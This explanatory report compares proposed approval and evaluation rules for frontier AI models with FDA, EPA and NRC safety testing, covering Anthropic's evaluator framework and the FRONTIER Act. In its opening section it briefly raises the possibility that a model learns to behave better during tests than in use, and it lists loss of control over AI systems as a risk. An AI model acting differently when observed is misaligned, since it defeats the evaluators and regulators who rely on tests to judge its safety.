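Safety tests have to measure the risk, and drugs and AI differ most in how well tests can do this. Drug reviewers know most of the ways a drug can do harm, and they have standard measurements for liver damage and statistics for estimating how often it occurs. Nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on the worst things a frontier model might do, and there may be some that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators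 apply to banks. The stress tests used before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave better during tests than in use.

Next, the regulator must be able to see that testing and development are taking place. Companies register a drug with FDA before they study it in people, and insurers rarely pay for a product they don't recognize. AI developers face no such checks and may not even document their internal tests, though data center operators could notice a large training run. FDA's view is also imperfect. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on the drugs it approved in 2008, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments.

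Finally, someone has to stop developers who evade the rules, including those abroad. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model could spread across borders. They do not assume countries will compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States but later moved toward the American standard.

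Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for requiring approval of AI models may not exist yet. They see the biggest obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they argue that these obstacles don't prove approval rules are impossible. Federal drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products from sale, and regulators gained the power to keep new drugs off the market a generation later. Regulators could learn from lighter AI rules in the same way, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst accidents may leave little chance to apply what they learn.

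A law that gave outside evaluators access to AI models and internal records would quickly make testing more visible. But they would have as much trouble as a government agency in measuring a risk for which no good test exists.

### Anthropic's framework

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed a law built around outside evaluators. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because the law would apply to it and its main competitors.

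The proposal covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these. Developers would test for each risk and publish a safety framework explaining how they test. They would also publish a system card with each major release. At least every six months, they would report publicly on the risks that remain after safeguards.

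Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start engaging at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of the latest risk report, covering whether the information was adequate, the analysis rigorous and the redactions appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. Evaluators could generally publish what they liked, except for confidential information.

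The evaluator would review the six-monthly report rather than approve models before release, so a new model could be on sale for months before an outside review of it appeared.

Anthropic thinks there should eventually be some way to block or deter unsafe models, and it offers lawmakers several options. Under the main one, an agency could act on four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
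2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job well.
4. The developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, or stop the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

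Lawmakers could limit these powers, for example by making the agency go to court for every remedy. They could also adopt what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", which would let the agency act only on the four violations and not on its own assessment of risk.

The effect is clearest for the developer that put 50 virology requests to its model and reported 50 refusals. Suppose its evaluator had two days and could use only the version of the model that refuses such requests. The agency could find the time and access inadequate and hold up the company's next model until someone did a proper evaluation.

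Now suppose a well-qualified evaluator spent two months with full access and agreed that 50 requests were enough. The agency's own virologists might think this absurd, but they would have no clear ground to act. They could judge only whether the evaluator had the time, access and skill to reach a sound conclusion, not whether the conclusion was sound or the model was safe.

Officials might still get around this limit. Anthropic would let an agency assess evaluators' qualifications case by case, so officials could argue that no qualified evaluator would have accepted 50 requests as enough testing. A court would then have to decide whether the officials were really judging the evaluator or the model.

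Limiting the agency's discretion would answer some of the objections to an approval agency. Officials could not keep demanding more tests out of nervousness, or invent a danger to punish a company. However, nobody in government could correct a careful, independent evaluator who was too lenient. Anthropic presents the rule as one option among several. It suggests that lawmakers might start with lighter powers and reconsider as models and evaluators improve, and that government evaluators could one day replace private ones.

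### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also rely on private evaluators. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees in July.

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
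| Size of developers that need an evaluator | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, though an agency could assign one at random | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Main grounds for stopping a model | Four listed violations | Imminent catastrophic risk |

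The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Private evaluators would therefore weigh benefits against risks, as the FDA does for drugs and the EPA does for pesticides.

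The evaluator would report at least every six months and send its findings to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not get them softened first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would address any problems, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether the plan was good enough. If Commerce doubted the findings, it could order a further assessment to check them.

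A developer that refused to give its evaluator access, or failed to respond to a report, could face fines of up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, the developer skipped a test that would have reduced its expected profit by $0.2 billion. Fines of $1 million a day would cancel that saving in 200 days, so they might sometimes be enough to change a developer's decision without a veto. But the bill does not list a fine for ignoring the evaluator's advice. It leaves Commerce to write rules on when a developer must take corrective action.

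Commerce would influence the tests mainly through the evaluators' licenses. An applicant would submit a plan describing its test methods, and Commerce could grant the license only if it found every part of the plan adequate. Commerce would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete. It would also have to do so if a model the evaluator had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

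Officials would thus judge the methods before anyone used them on a particular model. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports this arrangement because competing evaluators could keep improving their methods, whereas a law that prescribed one method would soon become outdated.

The government could stop a model only in an emergency. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its release, development or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

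This power is almost the reverse of cabined discretion. Anthropic's optional rule would let an agency act because an evaluator had too little time, but not because officials themselves thought the model was dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a model that officials thought was about to cause a catastrophe, but not one that nobody had tested properly. Neither rule would let officials refuse a model because its developer knew too little about the risk, which is why FDA refused the drug solithromycin.

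ARI objected that the July bill would leave developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The emergency power is an exception, but it would help only if officials recognized the danger in time, and they might need evidence from tests that the developer had not run.

The emergency section would also limit improvised restrictions on models. Any federal official, including the president, would have to use it to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could still try to restrict a model on other grounds.

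On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed adding assigned evaluators and corrective orders to the bill. Developers would no longer choose their own evaluators, and the government could order a repair without waiting for an emergency. The lack of that power is the largest gap in the July version. Both changes would bring the bill closer to approval regulation, although developers would still not need permission before each release.

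### Can evaluators be independent?

The obvious objection is that developers would pay the people who judge them. The July bill bars a developer from making the fee for its annual audit depend on the result, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. For the licensed evaluators who judge safeguards, the bill leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to Commerce. Even strict rules on fees would not stop a developer from quietly hiring someone else next time.

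The fear of losing a client is less likely to corrupt an evaluator that has many others, because losing its license would cost it all of them. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from each client and expects to keep each one for five years. An honest but harsh report adds a 20 percent chance of losing the client, so it costs the evaluator $10 million on average. If the evaluator has four clients, losing its license would cost it $200 million, so it would do better financially to be honest if a lenient report carried more than a 5 percent chance of losing the license. With only one client, it would lose $50 million, and that chance would have to be above 20 percent.

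These figures are invented, but they suggest that occasional repeat assessments could discipline an evaluator with many clients. Such assessments would work less well in this market, because few developers are large enough to need a licensed evaluator under the bill. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill would protect licensed evaluators from liability for catastrophes unless a victim could prove willful misconduct to a demanding standard of evidence.

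Developers may shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. Assignment would also remove evaluators' fear of losing a client, which caused the problem in the example above. It would work only if there were several good evaluators.

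Another remedy is for developers to pay evaluators through a shared fund. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded oversight body, and Anthropic suggests a common fund as one way to pay evaluators. If developers had to contribute regardless of the results, no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. Developers might still jointly press for easier standards. Company fees also fund much of the work of the FDA, EPA and NRC, but those agencies answer to Congress and the president, and a company cannot take its application to a rival agency.

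The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also relies on independent audits, but it is voluntary. An auditor who found a serious problem might embarrass a company into fixing it, but the accord would not give an agency the power to require the fix.

### Are there enough good evaluators?

Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Accountants can audit a company against standards developed over decades, but evaluators judging whether a model could escape its developer's control have far less guidance. The difficulty that Carpenter and Ezell find in approval regulation therefore applies here too. If nobody knows which tests are good enough, moving the judgment from an agency to a private firm does not solve that problem.

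Supporters can reply that this approach reduces the harm from false alarms while people learn how to evaluate models. If an evaluator with poor methods raises a false alarm, the developer can publish its disagreement and usually keep selling the model. If an approval agency makes the same mistake, nobody can use the model. Several evaluators could also try different methods on similar models, and others could compare the results. But the approach doesn't reduce the harm when an evaluator misses a real danger, because the model stays on the market, as it would if an agency had wrongly approved it.

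Anthropic wants the government to publish standards for evaluators, help fund new evaluators and explore licensing. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress on whether there are enough evaluators and whether they are independent of the industry. It would also let an evaluator hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole, so that one firm would not need experts in both virology and computer security.

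Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write its licensing rules, and existing developers would have to hire an evaluator within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. ARI expects the market to take years to develop, and points out that the July bill would override state laws immediately. Massachusetts is considering its own requirement, which the state Senate has passed but the House has not agreed to, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

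Even a skilled evaluator can miss what a developer does not show it. A company's own staff may know which test produced an awkward result or which model the evaluator never saw. Anthropic would protect employees who report such problems. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July bill, points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft. The bill would still let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but the essay argues that an employee who did so could lose their job.

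### Where the three views part

Supporters of approval, its opponents and those who favor outside evaluators disagree about five practical questions, as well as about how dangerous AI is. The records of the FDA, EPA and NRC are relevant to all five.

People disagree about what anyone can test. Requiring approval makes more sense if an agency can specify tests that reveal the main dangers, and less if the worst ones can't be measured reliably. People also disagree about who must prove what. Under an approval law, a developer would have to show that its model was safe, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the commerce secretary would have to show that it was dangerous.

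Government scientists, licensed evaluators, or private bodies that developers choose to work with could check the evidence. Speed matters more for AI than for drugs, because models go out of date much sooner. Regulators would also have to decide when an updated model still counts as the same product. Reviewers may never catch up if every update needs a new review, but if updates need none, a developer could win approval for one model and sell something quite different.

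## What drug, pesticide and reactor applicants must test

Congress told FDA to refuse drugs that lack adequate tests, EPA to refuse pesticides with unreasonable adverse effects, and the NRC to make sure reactors give the public adequate protection. A company can't tell from these phrases which experiments to run, so each agency has developed its own standard of evidence. FDA sets out what makes a clinical trial trustworthy. EPA publishes a list of studies and instructions for running them. The NRC lets a company use calculations as evidence if experiments have shown that the calculations are reliable.

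### How FDA defines a good trial

Section 505(d) of the drug law (21 U.S.C. 355(d)) requires FDA to refuse a drug for any of several reasons, including inadequate evidence of safety, inadequate manufacturing methods, a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and a misleading label.

The safety tests must use "all methods reasonably applicable", so companies have to do more as methods improve, even if Congress doesn't amend the law. In the 1990s, doctors learned that the allergy drug terfenadine could cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A warning sign was the lengthening of one interval on an electrocardiogram. Since 2005, FDA has expected the makers of most new drugs to measure that interval and rule out an average lengthening of more than about 10 milliseconds.

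Companies build up their evidence in stages. After laboratory and animal studies, a phase 1 trial typically gives the drug to 20 to 80 people to find tolerable doses and common side effects. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 in several hundred to several thousand. FDA wants more detail about later trials because they matter more to its decision. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* let a company change parts of a phase 1 trial that don't affect safety and report the change in its annual report. For phases 2 and 3, the company should submit a full plan, including what it will do if it has to change the design.

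The phase 3 trials usually decide whether FDA accepts that a drug works, and the agency has a detailed rule on what makes such a trial "adequate and well-controlled". According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the purpose is to separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". The company has to:

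- state the trial's objectives and its method of analysis in the plan;
- compare the drug with a control, such as a placebo, another dose or an existing treatment;
- select patients who have the disease, and assign them to groups in a way that minimizes bias, usually at random;
- keep patients, doctors and analysts from biasing the results, usually by hiding who got which treatment;
- measure the patients' response with a well-defined and reliable method;
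- analyze the results properly.

A trial can have the right design and still fail to show whether a drug works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, gives the example of a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in which patients can tell from the drug's effects that they are taking it. If the trial measures how far patients walk in six minutes, those who know they are on the drug may try harder. Another trial might lose so many patients that nobody can tell whether the drug helped or the sicker patients dropped out.

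A company may use an existing drug as the control and try to show that its own drug is not much worse, as Cempra did with solithromycin. But FDA points out that similar results could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Reviewers can conclude that both worked only if earlier trials showed that the existing drug has a large and consistent effect in similar patients.

FDA wrote these rules to test claims that a drug works. It has many guidelines on particular safety risks, but no equally precise rule for designing a safety study. A trial that proves a drug's benefit may be too small or too short to show that the drug is safe. In that case, according to the draft guidance, the company may need a larger, longer or additional trial.

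Companies can settle much of this with FDA before they spend the money. FDA wants them to discuss their approach no later than the end-of-phase-2 meeting and, if they plan to rely on a single trial, before that trial starts. They can also request a special protocol assessment, a written agreement on a trial's design. FDA can depart from the agreement if it later finds a substantial scientific problem, and good results on the agreed question don't resolve every other question. Lykos had such an agreement for its MDMA trials, but FDA later criticized the trials for failing to record effects relevant to abuse.

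### One trial or two

For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials because the 1962 law referred to "investigations" in the plural. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, but the FDA continued to treat this as the exception.

In February 2026, senior FDA officials announced that one trial would become the standard. According to Glance's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026), they reasoned that companies had long been confused about when one trial was enough, and that there were now other ways to be confident in a result. The draft guidance followed in June. In *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins interprets it as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance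 on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) also describes a shift away from two trials.

Under the draft, one ordinary good trial is generally not enough. FDA generally expects the company to also have strong confirmatory evidence, which would normally come from other controlled trials, for example of the same drug in a closely related disease. Otherwise, the single trial must be "highly persuasive", with a large enough benefit on an outcome such as survival, consistent results across groups of patients, and little missing data. FDA's divisions can still recommend a second trial. The guidance is not binding, and the agency says it can accept more uncertainty for rare or deadly diseases.

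Requiring a second trial helps most when few of the drugs being tested work. A typical trial has a 2.5 percent chance of making a useless drug look effective. Suppose that companies test 100 drugs, of which only 10 work, and that each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. With one trial each, nine working drugs and about two useless ones would succeed, so roughly a fifth of the successful drugs would be useless. If every drug had to succeed in two independent trials, less than 1 percent of the successful drugs would be useless. But if half of the 100 drugs worked, only about 3 percent of those that succeeded in a single trial would be useless.

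FDA uses the same reasoning in the draft. It may demand a stricter statistical threshold from a single trial when there is little prior reason to think the drug works. To protect against chance results as well as two trials do, the single trial could allow a false success only about once in 1,600 attempts. It would need nearly twice as many patients as an ordinary trial to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, so running one trial instead of two would save a company time and administrative work but would not greatly reduce the number of patients it needs.

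A bigger trial also can't correct a mistake in its design. If the outcome measure is misleading, doubling the number of patients makes the wrong answer more precise. The FDA acknowledges that even two trials with the same design can share a flaw, and that two with different designs may be more persuasive. For example, a company could test a diabetes drug on its own in one trial and alongside other drugs in another.

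### How many patients are enough

Dropping a trial also reduces the number of patients in whom a dangerous side effect could appear. The main benchmark for that number is E1, a 1994 guideline from what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common testing standards. E1 covers drugs for long-term use against diseases that are not life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug in total, including those who take it only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year.

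What 1,500 patients can show follows from a shortcut called the rule of three, which generalizes the solithromycin calculation. If none of *n* patients is injured, the highest injury rate *p* still possible at 95 percent confidence is the one that gives this result a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

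*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 1,500 patients suffers the injury, the company can rule out a rate above about 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. A drug that injures one patient in 1,000 would still have a 22 percent chance of injuring nobody in the trials. If a million people later took it, it would injure about 1,000 of them. ICH accepted this limit in the guideline, saying it did not expect trials before approval to characterize harms that affect fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000.

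The evidence is weaker for harms that take time to develop. Only 100 patients need to have taken the drug for a year. If none of them develops a particular injury in that time, the trials rule out a rate above about 3 percent. They may provide almost no evidence about injuries that take ten years to appear.

The rule also assumes that any injury the drug causes can be recognized as the drug's effect. A heart attack can't, because many patients have them anyway. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who have one during a trial from 2 percent to 3 percent. With 1,500 patients in each group, about 45 on the drug and 30 on a placebo would have a heart attack. If the drug were harmless, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 percent of the time, so the trial would probably not show whether the drug causes heart attacks. Yet the drug would give one patient in 100 a heart attack,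 five times the rate that the same trial could rule out for an injury that only the drug causes.

Knowing the early signs of a serious harm can make a small trial more informative. When a drug damages the liver badly enough to cause jaundice, and nothing else explains it, roughly one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. Reviewers call this pattern Hy's law. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000 would therefore cause this jaundice in about one in 500. A trial of 1,500 patients would probably include no liver failure, but it would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of the jaundice. The trial would need about 15,000 patients to have the same chance of including a case of liver failure.

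### EPA's list of studies

EPA relies mainly on animal studies because it can't ask a company to test a pesticide on thousands of people. Tables in its regulations (40 CFR Part 158) list studies of the product's chemistry, its toxicity to people, its effects on wildlife, what happens to it in soil and water, how much remains on food, and how much reaches the workers who apply it. The tables mark each study as required, conditionally required or not required.

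The requirements depend on how people will use the product. For a pesticide that farmers will spray on food crops, the company must run lifetime cancer studies in two rodent species. If the pesticide has no food use, EPA requires these studies only in certain cases, such as when people are likely to be exposed repeatedly over much of their lives.

Results can also trigger further tests, so EPA requires the more expensive tests only for pesticides that have given some reason for concern. For example, a company planning to spray a pesticide outdoors must find the dose that kills half of a group of honey bees. If that dose is below 11 micrograms per bee and bees are likely to encounter the product, the company must also test whether residues on leaves are toxic to bees. If the concern remains, EPA may require a field study with whole colonies.

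EPA's test guidelines explain how to run each study. A standard rodent cancer study uses at least three dose groups and an untreated control group, each with 50 males and 50 females. Rats receive the pesticide for two years and mice for 18 months. The highest dose should be toxic enough to show some effect without greatly shortening the animals' lives for reasons other than tumors. Without that instruction, a company could choose doses too low to show any effect.

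A company can ask for a waiver if a study would be impossible or useless. For example, it can't easily mix a gas into rats' feed. EPA has also dropped some studies from its requirements. In 2007, it stopped requiring a one-year study in dogs, after past results showed that the longer study rarely added much to a 90-day one. EPA could tell this only because it had decades of comparable studies on file.

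The results still have to become a limit on human exposure. Suppose that a company feeds rats 3, 10 or 30 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight each day. The rats on 30 milligrams develop liver damage, but those on 10 milligrams show no harm. EPA starts from the highest dose without harm and divides it by a series of safety factors:

| Step | Allowed daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) |
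|---|---|
| Highest dose without harm in rats | 10 |
| Divide by 10, because people may be more sensitive than rats | 1 |
| Divide by 10, because some people are more sensitive than others | 0.1 |
| Divide by 10, to protect infants and children | 0.01 |

Congress added the last factor in 1996, and EPA can use a different one only if reliable data show that children would still be safe. A toddler who weighs 12 kilograms could therefore take in 0.12 milligrams a day. If apples carried half a milligram of residue per kilogram, the toddler would reach the limit by eating 240 grams, or one large apple. EPA would also have to count residues in other foods, in drinking water and around the home. If the total exceeded the limit, the company might have to lower the application rate or remove some crops from the label.

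The factors of 10 are conventions. Two FDA toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed a combined factor of 100 in 1954, long before anyone could measure most of the differences it was meant to cover. The starting dose also depends partly on which doses the company chose to test. If the company in the example had tested 20 milligrams instead of 10 and found no harm, the allowed dose would have doubled. EPA can reduce this dependence by fitting a curve to the results at every dose.

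A one-year rodent study may have only 20 males and 20 females at each dose. If none of the 40 is harmed, then by the rule of three the true rate of harm at that dose could still be about 7 percent, which would be intolerable in people. EPA accepts such small groups because it then divides that dose by a factor of 100 or 1,000 to set the human limit, assuming that harm falls steeply as the dose falls.

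EPA does not usually make that assumption for a chemical that may cause cancer by damaging DNA. It draws a straight line down from the doses that gave animals tumors. In a simplified case, if 10 milligrams a day gave tumors to an extra 10 percent of rats, the line would reach a risk of one in a million at 0.0001 milligrams a day, one-hundredth of the limit in the table. The same experiment can therefore lead to very different limits, depending on how toxicologists believe the chemical causes harm.

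A list of required tests also covers only the harms someone thought to include. In 1996 Congress told EPA to screen pesticides for hormone-like effects, which the standard studies had not been designed to find. Scientists first had to develop and check the new tests, and EPA did not order companies to begin screening until 2009.

### The NRC's demand for a tested argument

The NRC can decide case by case what protection is adequate, according to a summary by William Ostendorff, then an NRC commissioner, which the American Nuclear Society cites. Ostendorff also wrote that adequate protection "does not mean 'zero risk'". The agency needs its own way to judge reactors because neither counting injuries nor dividing a dose by 1,000 would work for them.

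For new types of reactor, the regulation in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, known as 10 CFR 50.43(e), says what the evidence has to achieve. It applies to designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that use innovative means to stay safe, such as cooling that works without pumps. The developer has to show three things:

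1. Each safety feature works, as shown by analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these.
2. The safety features work acceptably together.
3. There are enough data to judge whether the developer's analytical tools are reliable, in normal operation and in specified accidents.

The third requirement keeps the developer from relying on a computer model that nobody has checked. If a model predicts that the fuel will stay cool after a pipe breaks, the NRC also wants measurements from similar conditions to compare with that prediction.

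Developers can instead test a prototype. According to the eCFR, a prototype plant has to resemble the final design "in all features and size", though it may have extra safety features to protect people during the tests. The NRC can also restrict where the developer builds the prototype and how it operates. Few developers would want to pay for a full-size plant before they could sell the design, so most have a strong reason to make their models convincing.

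NRC staff judge the rest of an application using the agency's Standard Review Plan, a manual that lists what to examine for each part of the plant, which rules apply and what results are acceptable. Many of the criteria are numerical. In a conventional water-cooled reactor, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after a loss of cooling water. An applicant may use a method other than the manual's but has to explain why it is as good. Because the manual is public, developers know in advance most of what the reviewers will ask.

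Reviewers look at accidents in two ways. In the traditional method, the developer assumes that an accident such as a broken pipe happens and that an important piece of safety equipment also fails. The developer then has to show, using cautious assumptions, that the plant would still keep radiation within the limits. This method doesn't require anyone to know how likely the accident is, but it covers only the accidents chosen for analysis.

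A probabilistic risk assessment covers many more chains of failures by estimating how often each would occur. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 30 years. Each of its two backup generators fails to start 5 percent of the time, and a last emergency cooling system fails 10 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, all four would occur together about once in 120,000 years (1/30 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 a year).

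But both generators may fail for the same reason, as they did at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded them. If one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both, the accident becomes nearly three times as likely, about once in 43,000 years. The developer would add up the estimated frequencies of every chain of failures it could identify, and compare the total with the NRC's benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. The failure rates in this example are invented, but they show why the estimate depends on records of how real equipment fails, and on whether the analysts considered shared causes such as a flood.

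### How NuScale tested its reactor

NuScale Power's small reactor is the kind of design that 50.43(e) was written for. According to the NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*, part of its safety evaluation of the current version, a plant would have up to six reactor modules, each producing about 77 megawatts of electricity. Water heated by the core rises, passes over the steam generators, cools and sinks, so the reactor needs no pumps to circulate it. The reactor can also shut down and cool itself without electricity.

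NuScale's reactor has no pumps, which removes one thing that can fail but also made much of the existing evidence inapplicable. Houser, Young and Rasmussen explain in *Overview of NuScale Testing Programs* that water flows through the module under conditions outside the range of existing commercial reactors, and that few measurements existed for those conditions. NuScale therefore ran separate tests of the fuel, the steam generators and the whole system.

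The fuel tests were meant to find the point at which steam starts to insulate the fuel from the water, causing the fuel's temperature to jump. NuScale ran them at a laboratory in Ontario, using a full-length mock-up with electric heaters in place of uranium. Between September 2012 and March 2013, it measured that point over a wide range of pressures and flow rates, and with the heat spread in different ways along the fuel. It then used the data to set operating limits and check its computer models.

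NuScale's steam generators consist of coiled tubes, which the company tested in Italy. In one set of experiments, it put instruments on a few separate tubes to measure what happened inside them. In another, it tested a whole bank of tubes under realistic conditions to see how the water inside and outside them interacted. The company started with parts simple enough to understand, then checked that its understanding still held when the parts worked together.

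To test the system as a whole, NuScale used a scale model at Oregon State University. The model was a third as tall as the real module and held 1/253 of the volume. Engineers designed it so that events would unfold at the same speed as in the real one. They simulated accidents such as a loss of cooling water and compared the measurements with the predictions of NuScale's computer code. NuScale later ran an upgraded version that more closely matched the current design.

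A scale model can't reproduce everything at once. If the model has the same general shape as the real module, those dimensions give it about nine times as much wall area per liter of water, so it loses heat through its walls faster. Scaling up its measurements directly could therefore overstate how quickly the real reactor would cool. The computer code has to predict what happens in the small facility, including the extra heat loss, before anyone trusts it for the full-size plant. This argument holds only if the physics in the code is right at both sizes.

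Even with this much testing, NuScale did not convince the NRC that it had resolved whether unstable flow could damage the steam generator tubes in an earlier design. The NRC certified that design in 2023 but left the question, including the method for predicting the flow, to whoever applied to build a plant.

In its review of the current design, the NRC staff looked most closely at equipment that had a formal safety function and whose failure would add much to the risk. For equipment that met neither criterion, the staff mainly checked that a failure would not disable something more important.

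### More freedom under the NRC's new rules

The Standard Review Plan is based on experience with large water-cooled reactors, and many of its criteria make little sense for a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt. Part 53, an optional set of NRC rules that applies to any reactor technology, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

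Part 53 keeps the principle of 50.43(e). Under eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, developers must demonstrate that each safety feature works through analysis, tests, a prototype, experience or a combination of these. They must qualify their computer codes for the conditions in which they use them, and analyze serious accidents with cautious assumptions. They must also assess risk systematically and update the assessment at least every five years.

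But developers have more say in how they show that a reactor is safe. The NRC's *Part 53* explains that they no longer have to assume that one important component fails in every accident, because the overall risk assessment is supposed to cover such failures. They can also combine a full probabilistic assessment with other systematic methods, or replace it with them. For the risk from less likely accidents, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires developers to meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC rather than a single numerical limit.

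This flexibility makes the reviewers' judgment more important. A reviewer can check a fixed criterion by comparing two numbers, but judging a novel risk assessment means deciding whether the developer chose a sensible measure and included the right accidents. Reviewers may therefore need more expertise under the new rules, even if applicants have to do fewer calculations.

The NRC wants to extend this approach to its older rules. In July 2026 it published a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (listed in Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The NRC says applicants could propose their own acceptance criteria in place of many existing ones, and that the agency would use data on how often events occur to decide which accidents applicants must design for. The proposal's standards for computer models would also require applicants to verify that their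 code solves the equations correctly, validate it against measurements, and quantify the remaining uncertainty.

### What each method depends on

The three agencies leave different choices to the company, and each relies on a different kind of knowledge to infer real-world safety from test results.

| | FDA | EPA | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency specifies | The features of a good trial | The studies and how to run them | What the evidence must demonstrate |
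| Main choices left to the company | Patients, outcomes and size of the trial | Doses and requests for waivers | The mix of analysis, tests and experience |
| Link from tests to real use | Patients like those who will take the drug | Safety factors | Computer models checked by experiment |
| Knowledge needed most | How the disease progresses and how to measure it | Which harms chemicals cause, and at what doses | The physics of the plant and how its parts fail |

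FDA's method depends least on understanding how the product works. A randomized trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, because the only systematic difference between the groups is the drug. But the trial needs many patients whose results can be compared, an outcome common enough to count, and a trusted way to measure that outcome. The Code of Federal Regulations notes that the features of a good trial developed "over a period of years" and that scientists recognize them as essential.

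EPA's list of required studies is the easiest method for a company to follow and for an official to check, but writing it took the most prior experience. Toxicologists first had to learn which organs chemicals damage, which animals show that damage and how long it takes to appear. They could then apply the same studies to hundreds of products. The list works well for a new pesticide that harms people in familiar ways, but poorly for one that harms them in a new way.

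The NRC's method can assess a disaster that has never happened, which the FDA's and EPA's methods cannot do. But it requires a theory good enough to predict the behavior of a full-size plant from experiments on its parts. Engineers have such theories for heat, water and steel, but much weaker ones for how operators behave in an emergency. This is one reason the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island surprised the industry. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the cooling.

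The agencies also make up for missing knowledge in different ways. FDA can ask for more patients, as it did with solithromycin. EPA can apply another safety factor, which lets a company sell the pesticide but limits how much of it reaches people. The NRC can ask for more experiments or a larger safety margin. If the developer still can't show that its models are reliable, the NRC can require tests of a full-size prototype.

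## Whether AI evaluations can meet a comparable standard

Most proposals for regulating frontier models list four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research. Developers already test for all four, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation needs tests that can identify and measure risk. The current tests vary in how directly they measure the harm itself.

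| Risk | What testers measure | Usual comparison | What still separates the result from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Answers to virology questions, plans that experts grade, laboratory work by novices | People without the model, or guesses about what they could do | Getting materials, making a weapon and releasing it |
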